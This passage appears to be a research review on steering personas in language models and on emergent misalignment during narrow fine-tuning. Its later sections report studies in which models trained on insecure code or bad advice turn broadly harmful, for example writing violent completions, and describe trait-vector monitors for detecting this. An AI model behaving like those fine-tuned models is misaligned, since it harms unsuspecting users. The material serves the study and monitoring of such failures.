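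If shots discounted a persona's prior in the same way, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds without shots would add only 0.4 to 1.3 after them, and the boundary in the phase diagram would have a different shape. The close fit across the grid is therefore evidence against a large discount in the persona experiments. However, a discount would barely change the probabilities in much of the grid, because log-odds of 4 and 6 both mean a probability above 98%. Comparing log-odds directly at different shot counts would be a stricter test.

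### Other traits and free-form text

The formula allows for only two alternatives, the persona and everything else. Bigelow and colleagues name this as a limitation, and they partly addressed it by testing a task with three possible answers. Llama had to label financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the labels switched around. The formula predicted the probability of the switched label with a correlation of 0.96, though Llama needed far more examples to learn the switch than to adopt a persona.

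The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already favours, such as an interest in science. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because probabilities that start high have less room to vary, and less variation reduces the correlation. But some of these curves rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula predicts.

Performance can fall as more examples are added to the prompt. On ordinary tasks, *AdapShot* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. Qwen 2.5 7B peaked at 256 examples on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and then declined. The persona experiments stop at 128 examples, so they would not show a decline that begins later.

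*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of examples when models write whole sentences. It gave two small models sample replies for all the Big Five traits, then asked them to express one trait. A classifier scored how often their replies matched that trait, from 0 to 1.

| Trait | Gain in Gemma 2 2B | Gain in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.99 |
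| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Examples plus a request can change free-form text a great deal. Openness gained little, probably because the models were already open. Agreeableness also gained little, but it must have had plenty of room to rise, since fine-tuning achieved gains of 0.97 and 0.95. Handa and colleagues tested only one prompt per trait, which is a single dose. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the traits that gained less have later transition points or would level off at a lower score however many examples the prompt contained.

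Ordinary text may not produce clean dose-response curves. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings followed the plot. Happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The model was rating a story, so its own persona may not have changed. But a real conversation is more like a story than like 128 consistent answers to a questionnaire, so its evidence for any one persona will also rise and fall.

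### Reading the persona before the answer

Measuring activations before the model replies also avoids the Yes/No format. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a plain list of first-person statements from one persona, followed by a request for another statement. The personas were psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. For each persona, they averaged the activation vectors after three lists of 128 statements to get that persona's vector.

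They then described the activation after a shorter list of new statements as a combination of the three vectors, with weights that add up to one. The results below are for lists of psychopathic statements at layer 6.

| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

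The weight rises at every step, without a threshold. Qwen 2.5 7B gave nearly the same end point, 0.955. The shape of the curve again depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis it bends upwards, because each fourfold increase from 1 to 64 statements adds between 0.10 and 0.13, while the final doubling to 128 adds 0.22. Per statement, though, that doubling adds less than the average over the earlier increases.

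The method limits what we can conclude from the table. The weights must be equal at zero statements because all three lists are empty. The persona vectors come from lists of 128 statements, so a weight near 1 at 128 means that two long lists from the same persona produce similar activations. The weight would still be near 1 there even if 1,000 statements changed the model further. At 16 statements, the low R² means that the three vectors explain only a sixth of how the activations differ between personas.

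Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement with the Yes/No questions, using five personas. At the last layer of Llama, the weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 as the number of shots increased. The correlation between this weight and the log-odds of the in-character answer was 0.92 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen. The internal measure therefore agrees with the behaviour, but the correlation was calculated across increasing shot counts, and any two quantities that rise steadily together would correlate strongly.

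They may explain why the weight stopped at 0.7 instead of 0.95. Suppose each statement belongs to one of the five personas and the other four would deny it. A Yes then identifies the persona, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits of information. A No rules out only one of the five, which gives log₂ (5/4), or 0.3 bits. Bigelow and colleagues' formula counts both answers the same because it includes only the persona and its complement. With more than two personas, the mix of Yes and No shots may therefore matter as much as their number.

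A change in activations can also look abrupt if the measure is all-or-nothing. Yan and colleagues gave 12 models examples of simple word tasks, such as translating into French or finding an antonym, and checked which of five tasks had the largest weight. After one example, the right task had the largest weight in 18% to 32% of prompts, where guessing would give 20%. After four examples, it did in at least 97%. This measure records only which task has the largest weight, so it would jump even if the weights had shifted gradually.

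They also wrote lists of 32 statements that mixed psychopathy with interest in science. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the list (correlation 0.985), so a half-and-half list left the model in an intermediate internal state. They didn't have the model write anything from that state. In a separate experiment, they trained a small network to predict rolls of three biased dice, then moved its activations to points between the vectors for the dice. Its predictions moved towards the matching weighted average of the three dice. If a chat model combines personas in the same way, its next word after a mixed list would be drawn from a weighted average of the psychopath's and the scientist's word probabilities, and the words it had already written would then favour one persona over the other.

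## What lies between two personas

A prompt that mixed statements from two personas left Llama in an internal state between them, but Yan and colleagues did not have the model write anything from that state. Steering experiments have partly filled this gap, suggesting that a model halfway between two characters can write as one coherent person with traits of both, or can contradict itself within a sentence, depending on the route the experimenters used to move it there.

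### Adding and subtracting traits

If traits combine in a model like ordinary vectors, averaging the vectors of two personas gives a point between them. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of arithmetic on the Big Five. They used Anthropic's method to build ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. They then multiplied the vectors by coefficients, added them and subtracted them. A judge model's scores for four of the vectors show that traits respond differently to the same coefficients.

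| Vector | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The unsteered model was already dependable, so the score had no room to rise. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak response to the self-interested vector to safety training. They describe most of the other effects as linear because scores on a personality questionnaire correlated with the coefficient above 0.9 for most traits. Scores can correlate that strongly with the coefficient without changing in equal steps. The nervousness scores in the table correlate at 0.95, although the last step is eight times as large as the first.

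To test combinations of vectors, the researchers rewrote the questionnaire as situations and had the judge rate the model's responses. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Different questions measure the two traits, so these results don't show that a single reply expressed both.

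On PersonalityBench, an independent test with about 90 situational questions per trait, steering Llama 3 8B scored 9.60 on average, fine-tuning scored 9.61, and prompting with a single adjective scored 8.39. Steering did better than fine-tuning on openness (9.81 against 9.66) and worse on extraversion (9.45 against 9.86). But the benchmark adds together the scores for the two opposite ends of each trait, so a method can score well by pushing the model to both extremes, even if it produces nonsense in between.

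Feng and colleagues also combined traits with a role. In one example, a prompt describes Marcus Johnson, who runs a food truck and should sound overwhelmed when a trade association invites him to its meetings. The unsteered reply politely put off the decision. In the steered reply, Marcus said that he was swamped, that the generator was breaking down and that he would think about it once he got through the chaos. He was still recognisably Marcus, but more frazzled. Across six models, steered replies won 73% to 91% of comparisons with unsteered ones.

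One character can easily be a stressed food truck owner, or be both outgoing and compassionate. Two whole characters can be harder to combine, because they may want to do opposite things in the same situation.

### Straight and curved routes

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that averaging the vectors of two characters often gives a point that corresponds to no persona at all. They collected about 2,000 persona descriptions, of which 500 were literary characters, and used each as a system prompt for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every persona answered 40 questions about concrete situations. The researchers recorded the activation vector at the end of each answer, subtracted the one the model produced without a persona, and averaged:

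x = mean(h with persona − h without persona)

Each persona thus becomes a point in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. By two statistical estimates, the points vary in only 15 to 23 independent directions around any given point, which is still many more than the five traits of the Big Five.

A low-dimensional set of points can also be curved. The Earth's surface has two dimensions, since latitude and longitude specify any place on it, but it curves through three-dimensional space. A straight line from London to Sydney runs through the inside of the planet. The shortest route along the surface is called a geodesic, and a surface like this, in any number of dimensions, is called a manifold.

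Straight-line interpolation between two personas x₁ and x₂ uses the formula

v(t) = (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂

where t runs from 0 at the first persona to 1 at the second. At t = 0.5 it gives their average. If the personas lie on a curved surface, this average may be far from all of them, like the midpoint between London and Sydney.

To approximate a geodesic, Xu and colleagues link each persona to its nearest neighbours, counting a link as longer if it goes in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ. They find the shortest chain of links between the two personas, smooth it into a curve, and use ten evenly spaced points along it as steering vectors. The curved route therefore runs past other personas in the collection, whereas the straight route is drawn without taking them into account.

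Curved distances also help predict behaviour. The researchers used each kind of distance to predict which of two personas would respond to new situations more like a third. Guessing would be right half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62% of the time and curved distance 68%. For the quarter of pairs where the two distances differed most, they were right 59% and 71% of the time. The surface therefore seems to be real, but distance along it is far from a complete guide to how a persona behaves.

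### The pediatrician and the trial lawyer

Xu and colleagues print the full replies from one pair of personas. One is a pediatrician who avoids conflict and looks for common ground, and the other is a trial lawyer who sees backing down as weakness. The curved route between them is 1.73 times as long as the straight one, which puts them in the most curved tenth of pairs.

The model is asked how it would respond to a colleague who criticised its work in front of the team. As the pediatrician, it offers to talk after the meeting and take notes, while as the lawyer it immediately rebuts the criticism point by point.

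| Position t | Straight line | Curved route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Welcomes the criticism, starts to push back, then breaks off and asks for a constructive discussion | Asks for the specific points and promises a thorough response at the next meeting |
| 0.5 | "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism" | Grants the valid points and asks for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence |
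| 0.7 | Defends the work, then concedes some merit, then defends it again, then asks to keep things professional | Disagrees openly and goes through the evidence, without making it personal |

Along the curved route, the response gets firmer in stages. At 0.3 the model puts off its answer, at 0.5 it plans a defence for later, and at 0.7 it defends itself immediately. Each reply could come from one person. The reply at 0.5 combines the pediatrician's preference for talking later with the lawyer's reliance on evidence, so it fits the definition of a blend.

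The straight-line replies also contain both characters, but as competing impulses. No reply belongs wholly to the pediatrician or the lawyer, so they aren't a mixture of separate pediatrician and lawyer replies either.

Xu and colleagues themselves labelled one set of replies coherent and the other incoherent, and their second example is less clear-cut. A cautious accountant and an impulsive street artist each have 48 hours to decide whether to take a job at a startup in an unfamiliar city. Halfway along the straight line between the two personas, the reply describes making a spreadsheet, feeling excited about the adventure and staying up all night going back and forth. Xu and colleagues call this an internal contradiction, but plenty of people would react this way. Halfway along the curved route, the reply describes checking the company's finances, visiting the city if possible, and accepting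 if both the numbers and the atmosphere are right. This reply is more decisive, but it isn't obviously more like a real person's.

### What the averages show

The main comparison covers 50 pairs from the most curved quarter, with at least 20 turns of dialogue at each intermediate point.

| Model | Coherence, straight | Coherence, curved | Smoothness, straight | Smoothness, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
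| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Coherence here means only how similar the replies at the same point on the route are to one another. A small language model turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. A model that hedged in the same way every time would therefore score well.

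On the straight line, average coherence fell from 0.72 at the ends to 0.43 in the middle. The drop could come from contradictory replies, like those in the example, or from a mixture of coherent replies by two different characters. If half the replies at the midpoint came from each character, with a similarity of 0.72 between replies from the same character and 0.14 between replies from different ones, the average would also be about (0.72 + 0.14)/2 = 0.43.

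Smoothness is the share of steps along the route at which a Big Five score moves towards its value in the second persona. Random movement would give a smoothness of about 0.5, so the straight line's 0.52 is hardly better than chance. A trait that jumped once and otherwise stayed level could also produce this figure, because random variation would decide the direction of all the other steps. The curved route's 0.69 is better evidence of gradual change, although nearly a third of its steps still went the wrong way.

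Human ratings are more direct evidence of coherence. Three psychology students rated 100 dialogues from 1 to 5 on whether the persona behaved like a coherent, real person. For the most curved pairs, dialogues from the curved route averaged 3.91 and those from the straight route averaged 3.18. For the flattest pairs, the averages were 3.72 and 3.65, respectively.

The two routes also score nearly the same on the other measures where the surface is flat, because they almost coincide there. In Llama, coherence on the flattest quarter of pairs was 0.68 with the straight line and 0.70 with the curve.

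Besides crossing empty space, the straight line has a simpler problem. The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the originals, so steering might be weaker in the middle. Xu and colleagues tried a method that avoids this shortening by turning steadily from one direction to the other, but it raised coherence only from 0.58 to 0.60 on the curved pairs in Llama. Following the unsmoothed chain of neighbouring personas raised coherence to 0.67, so most of the improvement seems to come from staying near known personas.

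All three models are small by current standards. Each persona is a single average vector, which discards variation in how a character behaves across situations. Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Average coherence at three intermediate points on the curved route was 0.66 to 0.69, lower than the 0.72 for Llama in the main comparison, and Xu and colleagues don't say which model the lower scores come from. The advantage of the curved route appears in all three models and in the human ratings, so it is probably real, but its size is less certain.

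### How one phrase can commit a reply

Intermediate probabilities can also produce replies that each come wholly from one character, as in the example of Qwen and Alex. Suppose that a model halfway between the pediatrician and the lawyer draws its next words from the average of their probabilities. "I appreciate the feedback" might have a probability of 0.4 for the pediatrician and 0.02 for the lawyer, so the model opens this way 21% of the time. After that opening, the odds are 20 to 1 that the speaker is the pediatrician. A second phrase that is also 20 times as likely from her raises the odds to 400 to 1. Over many replies, about half would come from each character, and hardly any would combine the two.

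The straight-line replies in the example don't follow this pattern. At t = 0.3 the model opened with "I appreciate the feedback" but pushed back in the next sentence. Averaged probabilities alone would make that turn unlikely, so steering to a point between the personas must have had some other effect too. It may have weakened the influence of the words already written, as steering with a high coefficient can. Removing the steering vector after the first phrase would test this. If the rest of the reply then settled on one character, the continued steering would be the cause of the oscillation.

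A single token can commit a model to one outcome, as is well documented outside persona research. In an early study of GPT-3.5, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through a reply token by token. At each position, they substituted every alternative token to which the model had given a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and generated 30 continuations from each. The final answers in these continuations show how probable each outcome was at that point in the reply.

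For one question, the model had to identify an actress by her birthday. For the first 33 tokens of its reply, the most probable final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia" as the first name, and nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. If it had written "Robin", most would have ended with a different answer. A plot of the reply's outcome probabilities would show a sudden flip at the single word "Mia".

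Such sudden changes were common in some tasks and rare in others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one in 63% of replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43% of replies to exam questions, and in none for a simple coin-flip puzzle. In story-writing, probably the closest of their tasks to playing a character, 7% of stories had one, or about two in 30. But these figures cover only the path the model took, which was the most probable one. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated that a story had, on average, only a 27% chance of reaching its end without the model drawing a word that would greatly change the likely ending, so such forks were frequent.

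Steering may come too late once the model has committed to an answer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They built a steering vector for a particular answer from 500 replies that reached it and 500 that didn't, then began adding the vector at different points in a reply. In a problem about the profit or loss on a book, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly often before the model wrote the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across positions, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would still reach the target answer without steering. The steering test used only four problems.

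Zur and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the probabilities of the final answers from Llama's activations partway through a reply. It did better with Llama's own activations than with another model's activations on the same text, so Llama's activations contain some information about where the reply is going that isn't obvious from the words. A similar classifier could track each persona's probability token by token, without generating thousands of continuations.

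*When Is Your LLM Steerable?* takes the prediction of success further.

This 2026 paper describes a classifier that compares the model's activations with and without steering over the first few tokens and predicts whether the finished reply will show the intended concept. On new concepts it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, so the outcome can be predicted a good deal from the early tokens. But the classifier also uses the steering conditions, so its success isn't all due to commitment.

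None of these experiments involved personas. Researchers could test commitment directly by steering a model halfway between the pediatrician and the lawyer, generating many continuations from each token of a reply, and having a judge identify the speaker. If the halfway state produces a mixture, continuations from the first tokens should be split between the two characters, and those that start a few phrases later should nearly all have the same one. If it produces a blend, the speaker should be the same intermediate character from the beginning.

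### Blends that hold together

Some blends are clearly coherent, such as the overwhelmed food truck owner and Judge LawBot, the AI judge that Lu and colleagues produced with a role prompt alone. The curved route adds examples in which the two blended characters would have acted in opposite ways.

The route also matters in simpler tasks, where it is easier to say what should lie in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering a model's answers to questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The most probable answer moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order when the steering followed a curve fitted to the activations, but probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other when it followed a straight line.

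*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model from activations that made it predict numbers averaging 300, with a standard deviation of 100, halfway towards those for numbers averaging 700. On the straight route, the predictions averaged 500 but spread out too widely, while on the curved route their standard deviation stayed close to 100. An even mixture of the two original distributions would also average 500, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. We would therefore expect a wide spread if the straight route led partly to a mixture, though other distributions could be equally wide.

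The curved route between personas may also pass through other personas, just as the days from Monday to Thursday include Tuesday, which is a day in its own right and not a blend of the two. The calm professional halfway between the pediatrician and the lawyer may be a third persona of this kind. Xu and colleagues could check this by finding which of their 2,000 personas lie closest to the midpoint and comparing the model's replies there with the ones those personas give under their own system prompts.

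## How misalignment appears during narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can choose the path from one persona to another when they steer a model, but in fine-tuning they choose only the training data, and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) determines the path. Researchers have studied persona change during fine-tuning most closely in emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of bad example makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Some describe the onset as sudden and others as gradual, but they used different measures and models, and their training steps differed greatly in size.

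### The original finding

Betley and colleagues tested whether insecure code alone was enough to cause misalignment. As Nadaf recounts, they trained a model on nearly the same code, but with the user requesting it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model apparently learns something from what the examples imply about the assistant, which harms an unsuspecting user in one dataset and does what the user asked in the other.

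The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Most of the model's answers did not count as misaligned, even on the eight selected questions.

Replies that don't count as misaligned can still be bad, though. Nadaf's own models, which he trained on narrow bad advice, had a misalignment rate of 27.7% but a mean alignment score of 34 out of 100, so the other replies averaged at most about 47. The misalignment rate also varied by question, from zero on some to nearly half on others.

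### Evidence for a late and steep change

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give the clearest example of a late, steep change. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

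They measured the gap in mean score between the two copies, which excludes any harm from training on code itself. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, their largest model, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40, then widened sharply and ended at 3.1 points. In a second run it ended at 4.4 points, and step 8 was again the last checkpoint without a significant gap. These are mean scores, so the steepness can't come from a cut-off like the one used to calculate the misalignment rate.

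Few models became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs, and three others did so in one. The table lists every run that ended with a significant gap.

| Model | Last checkpoint without a significant gap | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | Step 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | Step 24 | 96.6% |
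| Qwen3-235B, second run | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, pre-trained only | Step 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, pre-trained only | Step 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before the gap became significant. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early.

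These are the last steps at which a statistical test found no difference, so a small gap may have opened earlier. The checkpoints were also about five steps apart, with 128 examples per step, so the model saw about 640 new examples between checkpoints. We therefore can't tell a jump from a rise spread over several steps.

Other training data produced misalignment much earlier. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same unfinished sentences, on average after learning only 39% of the task. When misalignment appears also depends on the test. In the insecure-code runs, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, closely tracked progress on the coding task, with a median correlation of 0.85 in the affected runs. For the unfinished sentences, the median correlation was 0.04. A model can thus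 become less truthful while it is still learning to write insecure code, and only later start completing sentences with violence.

Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided the behavioural change during such training into parts. The change in alignment was only about 3% of the total, and alignment declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

Some researchers compare the onset of misalignment to grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) lists phase transitions in alignment alongside grokking and proposes a common theory for these and certain chemical reactions. The theory is speculative and doesn't establish when misalignment begins in a fine-tuning run.

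### Signs of the onset inside the model

Edward Turner and co-workers (2025), who are not the Turner group behind the early steering experiments, reported a sharp transition in a model with a rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* describes an attempt to find the same transition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from risky financial advice. The method tracks whether the adapter's weights keep moving in the same direction. If v(t) is the list of adapter weights at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between two differences:

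v(t − 5) − v(t)  and  v(t + 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the earlier and later points then lie on opposite sides of v(t), and +1 if the weights reverse direction. A sudden peak therefore means that the weights turned sharply.

The rank-1 adapter had such a peak near step 200, but the misalignment rate had already risen sharply soon after training on risky advice began. Later phases of training had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. The paper concludes that such turning points don't reliably mark the onset of misalignment. One weakness is that the paper compares the rank-1 adapter's peak with the rank-32 adapter's misalignment rates.

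In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) had more success with activations. They built vectors for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model being trained and measured how far its average activation had moved along each vector. A statistical model, fitted on other training datasets, then estimated the misalignment rate from these seven measurements. It flagged 213 of the 217 checkpoints where the measured rate was above 6%, and wrongly flagged five of the other 251.

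The measured rate passed 6% in 24 training runs. The estimate passed 6% at the same checkpoint in 16 of those runs, earlier in four and later in four. Internal state and behaviour therefore changed at about the same time, at least to within the ten steps between checkpoints. With low-rank adapters, the activations drifted over roughly 60 steps. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the drift reached its full size within ten steps.

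The total amount of drift predicts misalignment poorly. Two Llama runs that had moved equally far along the main direction of drift had misalignment rates of 4% and 29%. Fine-tuning on harmless advice about extreme sports moved Llama's activations 72% as far as fine-tuning on dangerous advice did, but the misalignment rate stayed below 0.5%. The statistical model did better because it used movement along all seven vectors. It was also trained on labelled examples of misalignment, which the search for turns in the adapter weights didn't use.

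### Whether the change reverses

*An Emergent Mirage* also includes something close to a hysteresis test, which trained the model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. In the first version, about 40 good examples were enough to make the model aligned again, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. Training history seemed to matter a great deal, since the same bad data had different effects before and after the good data.

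However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with good answers of similar length, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. Most of the apparent resistance had therefore come from the difference in length. The test alternates between entirely good and entirely bad data, so it can't show whether a model recovers at the same proportion of bad examples at which it became misaligned.

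### Misalignment as training loss falls

Step count is an uneven measure of learning, because a model may learn a lot from one step and almost nothing from another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with training loss rather than step count. Training loss measures how badly the model predicts the answers it trains on. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets.

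In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell. In such a relation, each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, and there is no threshold at which misalignment begins. Zhang and colleagues also saw fluctuations, and in some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, leaving few intermediate values for checking the shape of the curve.

They then varied the learning-rate schedule, hoping to find one with which the model learned the financial advice equally well but became less misaligned elsewhere. The differences between schedules shrank as they tested more replies. Misalignment seemed to depend more on how well the model had learned the bad advice than on the schedule.

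The logarithmic relation is compatible with a sudden rise in misalignment during training. If the loss halves in the first few steps and then hardly moves, misalignment will rise steeply in those steps and then level off.

### The first training step

Nadaf asked whether training pushes a model towards misalignment from the very first step. The optimizer he used moves every trainable weight by the same amount in its first step, either up or down, depending on which reduces the training loss. Call this list of ups and downs u. The pull on the misalignment margin M, which compares the log-probability of a misaligned answer with that of an aligned one, is then

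R = ∇M · u

where ∇M lists how much M would change for a small increase in each weight. A positive R means that the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more probable.

Nadaf calculated R on 75 groups of prompts, for insecure code and for the same code in an educational setting. The pull was stronger for insecure code in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the pull common to both datasets. Across the groups, the R values for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

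Other kinds of text had an effect in the same direction. Nadaf also measured the cosine between u and ∇M to compare datasets regardless of gradient size.

| Training text | Cosine with the direction of rising misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary, harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code, with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

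A harmless chat dataset therefore pulls slightly harder than insecure code. I wouldn't call the first step an early sign of emergent misalignment, since most of its pull seems to come from training on any real text. Only the small difference between the insecure and educational versions relates to intent. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in fully fine-tuned models, where training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum produced some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers produced more.

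The first step did predict which prompts would change most. Nadaf measured the margin at six checkpoints and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 between its movement on each group of prompts and the initial reading R. The slope, or movement per unit of R, was 1.57 × 10⁻⁶ at step 20 and 1.60 × 10⁻⁶ at step 375.

The constant slope indicates that the part of the margins' movement predicted by the first step happened quickly and was complete by step 20. If the margins had kept moving at the same rate, the slope would have been about 19 times as large at step 375 as at step 20. The slope only describes differences between prompts, so the average margin may still have risen after step 20.

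This early shift hardly affected what the models wrote. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The original model gave none in 400 replies. Educational code had largely prevented misalignment in the original experiment, but it did no better than insecure code in this 14-billion-parameter model.

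### Misalignment inside and outside the training domain

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical or sports advice, and tested them on subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY to compare behaviour inside and outside the training domain. They made the same comparison for sycophancy. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² across all their runs, and for one model they also varied settings such as the amount of data and the number of passes through it.

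The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, turns 16% into −1 and 84% into 1, but it would turn 0% into minus infinity. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore count k unsafe replies out of n as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) before transforming. They then fit a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

The slope b is the number of standard deviations by which the outside rate rises when the inside rate rises by one.

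| Behaviour and domains | What the researchers trained | Slope b |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice, medical to DIY | All layers, five models | 0.56 to 0.70, depending on the judge |
| Unsafe advice, medical to DIY | First three layers only | 0.63 |
| Unsafe advice, medical to DIY | Last three layers only | 0.37 |
| Unsafe advice, sports to medical | All layers, OLMo-3-7B | 0.16 |
| Unsafe advice, sports to medical | All layers, the other four models | 0.39 to 0.66 |
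| Sycophancy, legal or medical to others | First or last three layers | About 1 |

For medical advice and DIY, a single line relating misalignment inside the training domain to misalignment outside it accounted for 97% of the variation (R²) among runs from all five models. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or adapter rank mostly moved a model along this line, so a run with less misalignment outside the domain had usually just learned less inside it. Training only the last three layers changed the line. In pairs of runs with the same unsafe rate in their own domain (at least 50%), the run with the last layers trained was typically 28 percentage points safer outside that domain than the run with the first layers trained.

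To see what such a line implies, take a slope of 0.6 and an invented intercept of −0.8.

| Unsafe replies inside the domain | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies outside it | 2% | 8% | 21% | 42% | 67% |

The outside rate has no separate threshold. It rises by 25 points while the inside rate rises by its final 14, so a model that has nearly finished learning the bad behaviour in one domain can still get much worse in others.

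When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models, it also predicted results for the fifth, though less accurately. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points in both cases. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the held-out model's average. The worst result was for OLMo on cooking questions, where the rates barely varied, so there was little to predict.

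The points in these fits come from runs with different settings, so the line doesn't trace a single model's path through training. The points would fall on the line whether both rates rose smoothly or jumped together. For these advice domains, the fits do make it less likely that misalignment suddenly spreads to other subjects while behaviour in the original domain stays the same.

### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

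Nadaf also tested whether a structure that exists before fine-tuning causes the misalignment. He gave the original model the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking.

He did this in four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports) and, in each, kept the four directions that best captured the differences. These directions define a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. The model therefore seems to represent reckless speakers similarly in all four domains.

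To remove the subspace, Nadaf subtracted the part of each activation vector that lay in it. For a single direction u of length 1, this is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

and for a subspace the subtraction covers several directions at right angles to each other. He applied this at every training step while the model learned from bad advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned replies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
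| Block weight changes along the subspace during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without blocking |
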